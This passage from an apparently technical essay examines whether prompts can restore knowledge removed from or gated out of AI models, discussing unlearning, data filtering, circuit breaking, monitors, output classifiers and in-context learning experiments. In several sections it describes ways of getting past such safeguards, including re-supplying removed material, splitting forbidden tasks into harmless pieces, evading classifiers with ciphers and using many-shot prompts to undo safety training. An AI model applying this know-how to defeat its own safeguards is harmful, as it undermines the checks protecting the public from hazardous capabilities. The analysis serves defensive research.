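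Developers also have commercial reasons to improve this skill. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) proposes a change to unlearning methods that preserves "contextual utility", a model's ability to use removed knowledge when it reappears in the prompt. The model still forgets the knowledge when the prompt doesn't supply it. This suits a company that removes an outdated policy from a model but later wants the model to read it in a prompt. The same ability weakens a gate on hazardous knowledge, because a user can put the removed material back in the prompt.

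### When partial recovery is enough

The formula for ununlearning describes full recovery, but an attacker may need much less. *CL-bench* counts a task as solved only if the answer passes all of its checks, an average of 16.6 per task, so some answers that fail would still be useful.

In one task, Gemini 3 Pro had to plan an urgent drone delivery of hazardous material using the manual in its prompt. It correctly rejected a function that did not exist, but its plan left out the mandatory airspace request and never filled in the drone's number or destination. It passed two of the task's four checks, and the delivery could not have gone ahead.

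A partial success is more useful when the user can easily test it. A user can test an exploit by running the code. If each attempt at an exploit succeeded independently one time in five, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 89% of the time. The true figure would be lower because real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, but a patient user could still get a working exploit. In a laboratory, a wrong step may waste weeks, and a novice may be unable to tell which step was wrong. A gate on cybersecurity knowledge is therefore probably easier to defeat through the prompt than one on virology, even if the model recovers the same share of each.

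### The call for filtering

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need to filter both the queries a model receives and the responses it gives, whatever they do to the weights. They argue that removing knowledge once is not enough because users can keep trying to put it back.

This conclusion is somewhat stronger than the argument supports. If nobody can write the description, or the model cannot use it, the gate may hold without a filter. But a developer can rarely be sure of this in advance because, as the paper notes, it is hard to predict what a model can infer once a user combines new facts with those the model already has.

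The authors also doubt that filtering can be complete, partly because the same query can be harmless in one context and dangerous in another. They consider teaching the model that certain knowledge is off limits, but this requires the developer to foresee the harmful uses. It is also unlikely to withstand mosaic attacks, in which a user splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. Refusals can also leak information, because if a model declines to explain one particular recipe, the user can infer that it is worth pursuing.

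If this argument is right, developers of open-weight models have no remedy, because nobody can enforce a filter on those models. The only remaining obstacles would be the difficulty of finding a good description and the limits of the model's ability to use it.

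## The case for gating weights and context together

An operator that worries users will restore denied knowledge through the prompt can control the prompt as well as the weights. Supporters of doing both use the weight gate to determine what knowledge the model has before it receives any context, and the context gate to determine what a particular session may add. They also expect each gate to make the other easier to run. If the model lacks a subject, users have to supply a lot of text about it, which the operator can notice. And if the operator can return knowledge to trusted users through the context, it can remove more of that knowledge from the weights without denying it to them.

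### A database that only trusted sessions can read

The simplest version of this idea appears in a footnote to *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text filtered to remove hazardous biology, and the models could still use such material when it appeared in the prompt. The researchers count this as a weakness in a model that anyone can download, but suggest it could be useful in a hosted one. The provider could grant access through in-context learning, by letting the model consult databases of dual-use knowledge only when it serves trusted users.

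The footnote gives no design. In one possible design, when a vaccine researcher makes a request, the host confirms who she is and gives her session permission to search a virology database. The search places a few relevant passages in the context, the model answers from them, and the passages are removed when the session ends. An unverified user who asks the same question uses the same weights but has no access to the database.

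This has practical advantages over a module. The host can add, correct or withdraw a document without any training, set permissions document by document, and log what each session read. It can also use a broad filter on its training data, because biologists could use the database to get back harmless material that the filter removed. The strictest filter in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, about 9% of the text in the final training stage. A classifier that rechecked those documents cleared almost half of them.

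Trusted users would still get less than a module could give them, because a few passages cannot replace training on a whole subject. For these users, the host would also have to give up circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles the model's processing of hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues present circuit breaking as a complement to filtering because it stopped their models from using hazardous passages even when those passages were in the prompt.

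A more serious difficulty is that closing the database withholds only what outsiders cannot find elsewhere, and anyone can paste in a published paper. In another footnote, O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool probably adds little for someone who could run the search themselves. But their argument does not cover a user who already has the papers and wants the model to reason about them, so the host also has to check what users paste in.

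### How removal could make monitoring easier

When Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues posted GRAM on the forum LessWrong in July 2026, a reader asked whether it would remain useful once models can keep learning and re-derive any knowledge they lack. Someone replied that the question applies equally to data filtering, and that both methods would remain useful. They gave two reasons, considering only in-context learning.

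One argument was that the developer of a closed model can monitor the context. If a user enters a large amount of virology text, the developer can flag it before the model turns it into dangerous instructions.

Gating the weights makes the context monitor's task easier. If the weights hold the virology, a user may need only a short question that looks like coursework. Otherwise the user has to send the virology too, and every passage gives the monitor another chance to detect it. A sceptic could argue that the weight gate is redundant, because a reliable monitor would stop dangerous requests even with the knowledge in the weights, and an unreliable one would let the virology through anyway. That argument assumes the monitor's task is equally hard in both cases.

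Suppose the monitor misses one hazardous passage in ten. If the misses are independent, a user who needs three passages would get all of them through about once in a thousand attempts. But the misses may well be correlated, because a user who finds a language or wording that the monitor handles badly can use it for all three passages. In that case, needing three passages instead of one adds almost no protection.

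Honest users also send long documents. A student who uploads a virology paper for a summary sends the same text as an attacker who needs it, so a monitor that checks only the text will block both or allow both. Telling them apart requires some information about the user.

The other reason was that a model without virology may have to process millions of tokens to derive what a trained model has already learned, so removal hinders an attacker even if nobody is monitoring the model's use. The reply gave no figures, and the argument is weak for a user whose question depends on a few pages.

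### Separate permission for retrieval, tools and actions

Much of what an agent reads comes from databases, file stores and search tools that the host runs, so the host can check permission at the source instead of judging the text. Huang and Singh require such checks in their design for private experts. Retrieval systems, tools and downstream actions all need their own authorisation, regardless of the result of the gate on the weights.

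This is because their guarantee covers only the private experts. A denial keeps those experts from running but does not limit what else reaches the model.

Suppose the finance officer in the hospital example uses an assistant with a file-search tool. The weight gate correctly blocks the patient-records adapter. But if the tool logs in with its own account, which can open every folder, it will fetch the patient records and the model will answer from them. To prevent this, the tool has to check the officer's permissions as well as its own. Actions also need their own permission checks, because a rule about who may load a cybersecurity module does not determine who may run the resulting code against a live server.

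Separate checks of this kind follow from least privilege, a 1975 security principle that each user or program should get only the permissions its task requires. Roland and colleagues use the same principle to justify giving users different modules.

Huang and Singh already gate one kind of context, the KV cache. Their system labels each cache with the permission decision, the model version and a fingerprint of the checkpoint, and rejects a mismatched cache before the model runs. Without that check, a denied request could reuse attention states that the private experts helped compute. Their guarantee does not cover authorised users who copy answers to unauthorised ones. If the cardiologist forwards an answer to the finance officer, it enters the officer's session as ordinary pasted text, with no label to check.

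### Checking the output

A capable model might also work out missing knowledge from general principles, a possibility that the forum reply set aside. No restricted module would run and no restricted document would enter the context, but an output check could still catch the result, because the check does not depend on whether the ability came from the weights, the prompt or the model's own reasoning.

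Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes an output check that takes the user's identity into account. The dilemma in the title is that the same answer can be harmless or harmful depending on who receives it and why. Refusal training and ordinary classifiers have to infer the user's purpose from the request, and the user can lie. Wybitul would use verified facts about the user instead:

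1. The developer defines risk categories, such as advanced virology, and publishes the credentials that each category requires.
2. Classifiers assign the model's output to a category.
3. The system releases the output only if the user holds the right credentials.

A first version would have two levels. Most content would need no verification, while advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require an institutional email address and confirmation from an authorised person at the institution. If the classifier shows with high confidence that an unverified user is about to receive restricted content, the system would refuse and explain which credentials are missing. Borderline outputs would go through with extra logging and a later review, so an attacker who keeps every answer borderline might obtain a lot of help before anyone reacts.

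The scheme is meant to stop mosaic attacks, which Wybitul calls decomposition attacks. Someone who wants to help a virus avoid the immune system could ask which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A filter that checks this question in isolation would probably allow it. Wybitul's rules classify the answer as restricted virology, so unverified users do not get it, even with a textbook in the prompt. This also excludes independent students with a legitimate interest. Wybitul acknowledges that false positives, unequal access and loss of privacy are inherent drawbacks of the framework.

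The scheme depends on the classifier recognising the content. Hosts want fast answers, which favours small classifiers. But a stronger model can write text that a small classifier does not understand, for instance in a cipher. Wybitul calls this a capability gap and suggests closing it by building the detector into the model. Gradient routing would train a small expert module on examples from one risk category, and a gate would learn to open whenever the model needs that expert. When the gate opens, the system would check the user's credentials.

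This detector is hard to combine with a load-time gate. A host that removes the virology module for denied users may also remove the part that triggers the alarm. The detector's gate might also stay shut when the prompt supplies the virology, since the model's own expert is then less needed, or it might open anyway because it learns to respond to text about virology. Wybitul presents the design as theoretical and reports no experiment that would show which happens.

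### Who controls the context

Hosts control some parts of the context much more than others. They write their own instructions and choose what their databases contain. They can restrict which pages a search tool fetches, but other people wrote those pages. They can read what a user pastes in, but they cannot choose it. Permissions are therefore safest when they depend on the parts the host writes.

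*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) takes this furthest, with a method called token inoculation. The hazardous knowledge stays in the weights, and the model is trained to use it only when a special marker appears at the start of its own turn. Only the serving software can write to that position, so a user who pastes the marker into a prompt gets a refusal. This reverses the restricted database's arrangement, since the weights hold the knowledge and the context supplies only the permission. Trusted users can draw on everything the model learned without having to retrieve it, but so can an attacker who gets around the marker, because nothing has been removed from the weights.

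Each approach relies on something that the host no longer controls once it releases the weights:

| Approach | What the host has to control | What users can do with released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted database | The database and whatever users paste in | Attach documents of their own |
| Monitoring | Every route by which text enters | Run the model unmonitored |
| Separate permission for tools | The identity service and every tool | Connect any tool they like |
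| Output check | The answer before the user sees it | Remove the check |
| Access marker | The position where the marker goes | Write the marker themselves |

Restricting the database still gives some protection, because a developer can publish the weights but keep the documents private, so users need another source. O'Brien and colleagues expect good material to be a bottleneck for attackers who finetune a released model. They cite a cost of over $200,000 for the WMDP datasets and tests, which cover only a fairly harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. However, a user who adds documents to the prompt for help with one problem needs far less text than an attacker who finetunes the model.

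Developers can also make a released model harder to retrain. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that deliberately made the model worse at medical text. At 1 billion parameters, retraining this model to the level of an unfiltered one took over 20 times as many tokens of biomedical papers as retraining a model that had only been trained on filtered text. The method makes finetuning much harder, but it may not make it harder for the model to use a medical paper in the prompt.

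Released models weaken the gates on hosted ones as well. A user whom a host turns away can give the same papers to a model on a private machine, without any checks. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by six to twelve months. A context gate on a hosted model therefore withholds only the capabilities that the best downloadable model would lack even with the same papers.

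## Can a prompt teach what the loaded weights lack?

When Brown and colleagues presented GPT-3, they left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or only recognises one from its training. Later experiments have found both effects, and their balance depends on the task, model size and the form of the material in the prompt.

### Recognising a task and learning a task

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the examples identify the task, and the model does it using what it learned in training. A few film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" are enough to identify the task as judging sentiment, even if some of the labels are wrong. In task learning, the model learns a new rule for turning inputs into labels, so it needs examples that show which label belongs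 to which input.

If a model uses recognition alone, its prediction depends on the set of inputs and the set of labels, but not on how they pair up:

$$p\big(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big) = p\big(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}\big)$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the example inputs and their labels, and $x_{\text{test}}$ is the new input. To separate the two processes, Pan and colleagues altered the labels in prompts for 16 classification datasets:

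- Gold prompts had the correct labels, so both processes could help.
- Random prompts had labels drawn at random from the usual set, so only recognition could help.
- Abstract prompts replaced each label with an arbitrary number, letter or symbol and gave no instructions, so the model had to learn the rule from the pairs. The researchers drew a new assignment for every prompt, because models already associate "0", for instance, with negative labels.

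The experiments covered three families of models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. With random labels, scores stayed roughly flat as the models grew and as the number of examples rose. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. With abstract labels, small models gained little from extra examples, while large ones improved steeply. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples to match the scores they reached with correct labels.

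Task learning is the threat to a well-made gate, and these results suggest that it grows with scale. Recognition alone doesn't get around such a gate, because a set of virology questions and answers might help a denied model recognize the subject, but the model has no virology knowledge to use.

However, a model that learns that "7" stands for "positive" has only learned a new label, and it still judges the review with the sense of sentiment it acquired in training. Models also improved more slowly on the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the models may be mapping the examples back to concepts they already have, which would make task learning an advanced form of recognition. A gate fails only if the model can use a prompt to build a skill that its loaded weights lack, and tests with renamed labels cannot show that.

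Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that recognition and learning compete while a model trains, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning. Two models of the same size could therefore differ in how much a prompt can teach them.

### How a prompt can act like a change of weights

A prompt doesn't change the stored weights, but it can have the same effect on a layer as a weight change. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact formula. The derivation is short if we leave out the residual additions.

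Let $a$ be the vector that the attention block passes on for the current token when the prompt contains no helpful context. With the context, attention passes on $a + d$, so $d$ is what the context contributes. The MLP block first multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, which gives

$$W(a + d) = Wa + Wd$$

Now look for a change $\Delta W$ that would produce the same result without the context. It has to satisfy $(W + \Delta W)a = Wa + Wd$, or $\Delta W\,a = Wd$. One solution is

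$$\Delta W = \frac{W d\, a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

because $a^{\top}a = \lVert a \rVert^2$, which cancels the denominator. Everything after $W$ then receives the same input as before, so the block's output is the same. The formula requires that $a$ is not zero. Many other matrices would also work, but Dherin and colleagues prove that this one is the smallest, as measured by the sum of its squared entries.

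For a worked case, let $W$ be the identity matrix, $a = (1, 0)$ and $d = (0, 2)$. Then

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (W + \Delta W)\,a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = W(a + d)$$

The change is a single column multiplied by a single row, the same form as the smallest LoRA adapter. For this one token, the context had the same effect on the layer as loading such an adapter.

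The equivalent weight change only partly resembles a module. A module applies the same weights to every token until the operator unloads it, but both $a$ and $d$ depend on the token the model is processing. If the next token has $a = (0, 1)$, the matrix above has no effect on it, and a different matrix is needed to reproduce the context's effect there. The model never computes any of these matrices. Once the context is gone, $d$ is zero and so is the equivalent weight change.

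The identity also doesn't show that the change is useful, since it holds even for a nonsense prompt or a network with random weights. To test for learning, Dherin and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression, where each prompt contains points from a new linear function and the model has to predict another point. They compared the implicit weight changes with ordinary finetuning on the same points. The two reduced the error in similar ways, and the changes pointed in similar directions. This gives some support for the view that models learn from prompts, but linear regression is very different from virology.

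*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to every token position and layer, and to the layer normalisation that real models use. Innocenti and Achour also tested it on linear regression. Their proof covers one step of generation rather than a whole answer.

The formula helps to show what a prompt can replace when a gate denies access to a module. The prompt's effect is equivalent to changing the MLP block's first matrix, which detects patterns, while the second matrix, which supplies the content, stays as training left it. A prompt can therefore change which of the core block's stored patterns respond, and attention can add content directly from the text. Neither can supply what is stored only in the denied module, so if the model regains the ability, it has to assemble it from the prompt and what the core block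 already holds.

Dherin and colleagues also approximated a context with one fixed matrix. They computed the exact weight change for each query in a sample, then found the single matrix that best fitted all of these changes. In a one-layer model, this matrix worked nearly as well as the full context on new queries, provided the sample was large enough. If the method scaled to language models, a user could turn a document into a small set of weights, and the designers of any system that let users load those weights would have to decide whether to treat them as text or as a module.

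### The part of the model that stays on

Roland and colleagues remove MLP blocks and keep attention on in every configuration. In the notation above, the gate removes one of the functions that act on $a + d$ but leaves the mechanism that produces $d$ running.

So a denied model can still find a technical term in its prompt, match it to the question and copy it into the answer. This could make a prompt look more effective than it is. If the prompt contained the specialised words on which the denied GRAM models' predictions worsened most, copying them would lower the prediction error even if the model understood the subject no better.

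A developer could also gate attention by giving each restricted subject its own attention heads. But the model needs general heads to follow any long text, and heads that can follow a recipe would probably also work on a laboratory protocol. If the developer withheld those general heads too, the model could hardly use a prompt.

Training partly determines how much a model stores in its MLP blocks and how much it leaves to attention. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) argue that training puts less pressure on a model to store information in its weights if the context already supplies it. They finetuned Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology, with eight documents before each question. They trained some models with documents from the question's own subject and others with documents from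 different subjects. The models trained with relevant documents did better when a test document supported the right answer, but worse without documents, and misleading documents led them to wrong answers more often.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also found that, during training, informative context moved the pressure to change from the MLP blocks to attention. They support this with a proof that longer contexts can lower the minimum information the weights must store for a given level of error, though the proof does not show that training reaches that minimum.

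If this effect holds at larger scale, it would weaken gates made of MLP blocks. A virology module trained on long, informative documents might store less virology, while the shared attention layers got better at reading it from the context. Denying the module would then withhold less, and a prompt would restore more of the lost performance. The published GRAM runs used contexts too short to test this. Developers do have a reason to limit the length of training contexts. In pretraining experiments by Uzunoglu and colleagues, scores on closed-book questions peaked at a training window of about 2,048 tokens and fell with longer windows.

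### Translating a language from one book

To test whether a prompt can teach something new, researchers need a subject that the weights lack. Kalamang, a language spoken in Indonesian Papua, comes close because the internet has very little on it beyond a single grammar book, according to *SIEVE* (2026). Tanzer and colleagues built a benchmark around that book in 2023. *Cartridges* (2025) lists the benchmark's materials as the grammar, a bilingual word list and 375 translated sentences, with shorter versions of the book for models that cannot process all of it.

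According to *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026), Tanzer's team, and then Google's Gemini team in 2024, found that leading models could translate to some extent with these materials in the prompt. The models still did worse than a person who knew no Kalamang and worked from the same sources, so the book contained more than the models extracted. The comparison is useful for a gate because it separates the difficulty of the material from the model's difficulty in using it.

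*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* found that most of the gain came from translated sentences, but the book's explanations also helped when the model had nothing else. Translating into Kalamang, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 11.0 with no material, 22.6 with the explanations alone and 34.4 with the whole book on chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. However, the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in each prompt predicted the scores, which suggests that the model was mostly picking up words.

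The study also trained a LoRA adapter for Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,200 sentence pairs from the book, then tested models with and without it. Its purpose was to compare finetuning with prompting, but the result is close to a gate experiment:

| Material in the prompt | Without adapter, into Kalamang | With adapter, into Kalamang | Without adapter, into English | With adapter, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
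| None | 2.7 | 18.5 | 12.5 | 23.0 |
| The book's sentence pairs | 7.3 | 13.0 | 22.9 | 26.9 |
| The same pairs with word-by-word glosses | 20.3 | 28.8 | 24.7 | 33.1 |

With no material in the prompt, the adapter raised translation scores by 15.8 points into Kalamang and 10.5 into English. If an operator withheld the adapter and a user pasted the same sentence pairs into the prompt, the user would recover 4.6 of those points into Kalamang (about 29%) and 10.4 into English (about 99%). A prompt with glosses, which label each part of a word with its meaning or grammatical role, did better than the adapter in both directions.

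These percentages are rough. The adapter was added to the base version of Llama, but the model without it was the instruction-tuned version, so the adapter isn't the only difference between the columns. The scores are also low, and the adapter was trained on a small set of sentences. A module trained on 40 million tokens would be much harder to replace. Even so, the table shows that the same material can recover little or nearly everything, depending on its format and the user's task. The adapter and the glossed prompt together beat either alone, so each supplied something the other lacked.

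A small model finetuned on Kalamang translated into it about as well as a large general model did with a prompt. NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 34.2 after an hour of finetuning on the book's sentence pairs, while Gemini scored 34.4 with the whole book in its context.

### Newer tests of learning from a description

Kalamang has become a less certain test because newer models may have seen the published grammar in training. Petty and colleagues avoided this problem by using invented languages. Each prompt contained a formal grammar that defined a pair of languages, with word lists and rules for building matching sentences in both. The model had to translate a sentence from one language to the other, and the researchers counted only exact matches as correct.

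GPT-5 was almost perfect with the smallest grammars and the shortest sentences. It did well when given only the grammar, and changing the word order between the two languages barely affected its accuracy. This is good evidence that it was applying the rules it had read, and counts against the conclusion from the Kalamang results that models get little from explanations. The task also required more than renaming labels, since GPT-5 had to use a whole system of rules that no training text contained.

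But accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew from hundreds of words towards the several thousand that a human language needs, and noticeably on sentences longer than 20 words. The usual errors were wrong words, invented words and words left untranslated. A prompt may therefore substitute well for a module that covers a small, well-defined system, such as a company's configuration language, but poorly for one that covers a large field. Newer models may handle larger grammars.

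Petty and colleagues also found that overlap scores such as chrF++ greatly overstated how often a translation was correct. The Kalamang scores probably overstate it too.

Developers can train models to make better use of such material. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, gave Qwen3-4B prompts with dictionary entries, translated sentences and, where available, grammar passages for several rare languages. They rewarded the model according to how closely its translation matched the reference. They then tested it on Kalamang and four other languages that the training had left out, with the same kinds of material in the prompt. The scores are for translation from English, on a 0-to-1 version of the overlap measure:

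| Training | Kalamang | Average of five languages left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 0.256 | 0.18 |
| Finetuning on correct translations | 0.286 | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.346 | 0.27 |

Finetuning on correct translations gave the best scores on the training languages and their close relatives, but it halved the average score on unrelated languages. Reinforcement learning improved the model's use of reference material in languages not used in that training. The skill of learning from a prompt is thus partly trained, and it lies in weights that a gate leaves on. A developer that trains this skill for commercial reasons may raise the recovery fraction for all its denied modules. The experiment covered only translation, so it is a guess that the skill would also transfer to other subjects.

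### More examples help, up to a point

*AdapShot* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) credits Agarwal and colleagues with the first systematic study of many-shot prompts, in 2024. They found large gains from prompts with hundreds of examples, and prompting sometimes rivalled finetuning.

*Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined how to get these gains with less computation. The researchers gave Gemini models up to 200 examples on tasks such as sorting questions into 50 detailed categories. On that task, choosing the examples most similar to the test question helped at first, but the gains nearly stopped after 50 examples. Random examples kept improving the score, especially between 150 and 200. The researchers then combined 20 similar examples with a large fixed set whose KV cache the server could reuse. This matched or beat the best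 other selection method and cut computation by up to a factor of ten.

These results remove two possible obstacles for someone trying to replace a module. Choosing good examples takes less skill when there are many of them, and reusing a long prompt requires fairly little compute. The user still needs a source of correct examples.

Adding examples can also make a model worse. Ou and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on several standard benchmarks and counted the share of answers that matched exactly:

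| Examples in the prompt | QNLI (does this sentence answer the question?) | CoLA (is this sentence grammatical?) | MathQA (mathematics problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.203 | 0.169 | 0.012 |
| 8 | 0.541 | 0.484 | 0.350 |
| 256 | 0.780 | 0.488 | 0.483 |
| 512 | 0.768 | 0.542 | 0.232 |
| 1,024 | 0.667 | 0.550 | Out of memory |

QNLI has only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 0.5. A score of 0.203 with no examples means the model often failed to answer in the expected form. Much of the first jump therefore came from learning the format, which is closer to recognition than to a new ability. The rise from 0.541 to 0.780 is better evidence that the examples improved the model's judgement. Adding more examples after that lowered the QNLI score. The MathQA score fell by more than half between 256 and 512 examples, while the CoLA score rose slowly throughout.

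An operator should not count on this reversal for protection. Ou and colleagues built a system that puts the most relevant examples first and stops adding them once the model appears confident. It scored 0.825 on QNLI. Users could also use trial and error to find how many examples work well.

A more lasting limit is that examples do not supply facts they don't contain. Llama-3.2-3B answered only about 23% of TriviaQA questions even with 1,024 examples in its prompt, because the examples rarely contain the answer to a new question. If a denied module held mainly facts, a user would need documents containing those facts, and a many-shot prompt would add little beyond the right format.

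Ou and colleagues also cite Zou and colleagues (2025), who found that models could handle 64,000 tokens when they only had to find examples similar to the question, but some got worse at 16,000 when they had to learn from all the examples together. A prompt is therefore probably least able to replace what a module learned from many cases taken together.

### Suppressed abilities and missing ones

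How many examples it takes to bring an ability back depends on whether the model still has it. Pan and colleagues describe a theory by Xie and colleagues (2022) that treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. The model acquires many concepts in training, and it uses the examples in a prompt as evidence about which concept applies. Let $O_0$ be the odds the model gives to a certain behaviour before it sees any examples. If each example is $k$ times as probable under that behaviour as under the alternative, and the examples are independent, the odds after $n$ examples are

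$$O_n = O_0\,k^n$$

Suppose safety training lowers the odds of a behaviour from even to one in a million, and that $k$ is 2, so each example doubles the odds. Twenty examples would make the odds even again, because $2^{20}$ is slightly over a million. If training had lowered the odds to one in a trillion, an attacker would need forty examples, only twenty more. Long prompts full of examples are a known way to weaken safety training. Real examples are not independent and $k$ will vary, so the actual numbers could be much higher.

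If the model never acquired the concept, $O_0$ is zero, and no number of examples can raise it. This gives a gate an advantage over refusal training, which leaves the concept in the model for the examples to select.

The odds stay at zero only if the model cannot build the concept from simpler ones, and there is now some evidence that models can build a great deal. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a transformer trained only on artificial sequences from many kinds of structured source, so its weights held no English or any other language. Its predictions of Wikipedia text in six languages still improved as it read more of each, even though its weights stayed fixed.

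The model learned slowly. Even with the full million bytes it could read, about 200,000 English words, it predicted Wikipedia less well than modern language models do. Predicting text is also an easier test than answering a technical question. But a frontier model with one module denied would already have the language and much of the neighbouring science, so it would probably need far less text to work out the rest.

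## Experiments that return removed knowledge through the prompt

To measure how much of a denied ability a prompt restores, researchers need a model that lacks knowledge of a subject, a matching model that has it, and text about the subject to give both. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments had all three for hazardous biology. Other teams have run similar tests on models that learned a subject and then went through unlearning, and got very different results.

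### An open-book exam for filtered models

The models in *Deep Ignorance* shared one architecture and trained on 550 billion tokens each, so any gap between the filtered and unfiltered versions comes from the data. For the exam, the researchers took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the collection that accompanies WMDP-Bio, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from them. They asked for questions with these properties:

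- An expert would know the single correct answer without the abstract.
- A non-expert would find the question hard without the abstract.
- A non-expert who had the abstract would find it trivial.

The closed-book version gave the model only the question and its answer options, while the open-book version added the abstract. EleutherAI, one of the groups behind the work, reports in its summary of *Deep Ignorance* that the filtered model scored close to chance on the closed-book version and slightly below the unfiltered model on the open-book version. EleutherAI suggests that the best scores may come from combining knowledge in the weights with information in the context, and the filtered model had only the context.

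Some multiple-choice questions can often be answered without knowing the subject. On the original WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest answer gets 46% right. A filtered model that scored near chance closed-book was getting little from such tricks, so its open-book gain almost certainly came from the abstracts.

Solved examples helped the filtered models much less than abstracts did. When the researchers put 16 solved questions before each WMDP-Bio question, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one, presumably because the examples did not contain the missing facts.

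EleutherAI compares the open-book exam to a search system that always finds the right document and never returns anything misleading. A real user would first have to find the right paper, so the exam probably overstates how easily someone could restore the knowledge.

### Why circuit breaking blocks the passage

Filtered models that had also gone through circuit breaking scored poorly on the same test, even with the answer in the prompt.

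Circuit breaking starts from a trained model and needs sample text on the forbidden subject. The researchers added low-rank adapters at six layers and trained them to keep the model's internal vectors unchanged on harmless text and to make those vectors orthogonal (at right angles) to the original model's vectors on hazardous text.

A small example shows what this does. Suppose the original vector for a token in a hazardous passage is $(3, 4)$, and a later layer detects its content by taking the dot product with $(0.6, 0.8)$:

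$$0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5$$

If circuit breaking turns the vector to $(-4, 3)$, the same detector gives

$$0.6 \times (-4) + 0.8 \times 3 = 0$$

Orthogonality does not prove that the information is gone, because a different detector could still recover some of it from the new vector. But the later layers were trained to use the old direction, and the new vector has no component along it.

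A model trained on filtered data has not learned the subject, but its training has not damaged how it processes text about it, so attention can still copy the answer from an abstract in the prompt. In a circuit-broken model, the adapters scramble the representations of hazardous text, whether the model wrote it or the user pasted it in. Later tokens then attend to keys and values that no longer carry the abstract's content in a usable form.

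Circuit breaking is also far easier to undo than filtering. Finetuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid it but left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged. No defence in the study withstood finetuning combined with a prompt that supplied the relevant information. Circuit breaking is therefore mainly useful to an operator who keeps control of the weights.

### Unlearned models that cannot use the facts they are given

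*Forget to Know, Remember to Use* found a similar but unintended failure in unlearned models. The researchers used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, whom a model can know about only from finetuning on TOFU. They applied six unlearning methods to two finetuned models, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-8B, to remove 5% of the material. They then asked about the removed facts, first without and then with the relevant fact in the prompt.

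All six methods harmed the models' use of facts supplied in the prompt. One prompt stated that an author named Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi. After unlearning with the NPO method, Gemma answered that she grew up in Tokyo. After unlearning with RMU, it produced meaningless letters.

The table shows the share of answers that a language model judged correct for the three methods with the best balance of forgetting and general performance. A human marker agreed with the model on 97.5% of 120 sampled answers. The last two columns show results for the same methods after the researchers' proposed repair.

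| Model | Method | No fact in the prompt | Fact in the prompt | Repaired, no fact | Repaired, fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2B | RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-2B | UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | NPO | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | RMU | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

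The size of the damage depends on what each method changes. RMU works on the vectors inside the model, as circuit breaking does. For text $x$ on the removed subject, it minimises

$$\lVert h(x) - c\,u \rVert^2$$

where $h(x)$ is the vector at a chosen layer, $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ sets its length. If training succeeds, all text on the subject produces nearly the same vector, and later layers cannot tell one fact from another.

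NPO instead lowers the probability of the correct answer to each forgotten question. The answer stays somewhat unlikely even when the prompt states it, but the model can still read the prompt. UNDIAL trains the model towards altered answers without directly penalising the old ones. It removed the least knowledge and did the least damage to the model's ability to read the prompt.

This failure did not show up in general test scores. On Gemma, RMU scored highest of the three methods on material outside the forgotten set, although the model could not use any of the forgotten facts when they were in its prompt.

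### The same damage as a fault and as protection

The researchers treat this loss as a fault and add a term to the training objective to repair it. For each forgotten question $q$, they also show the model a prompt with the relevant text $c$, and penalise the difference between its predictions and those of the original model:

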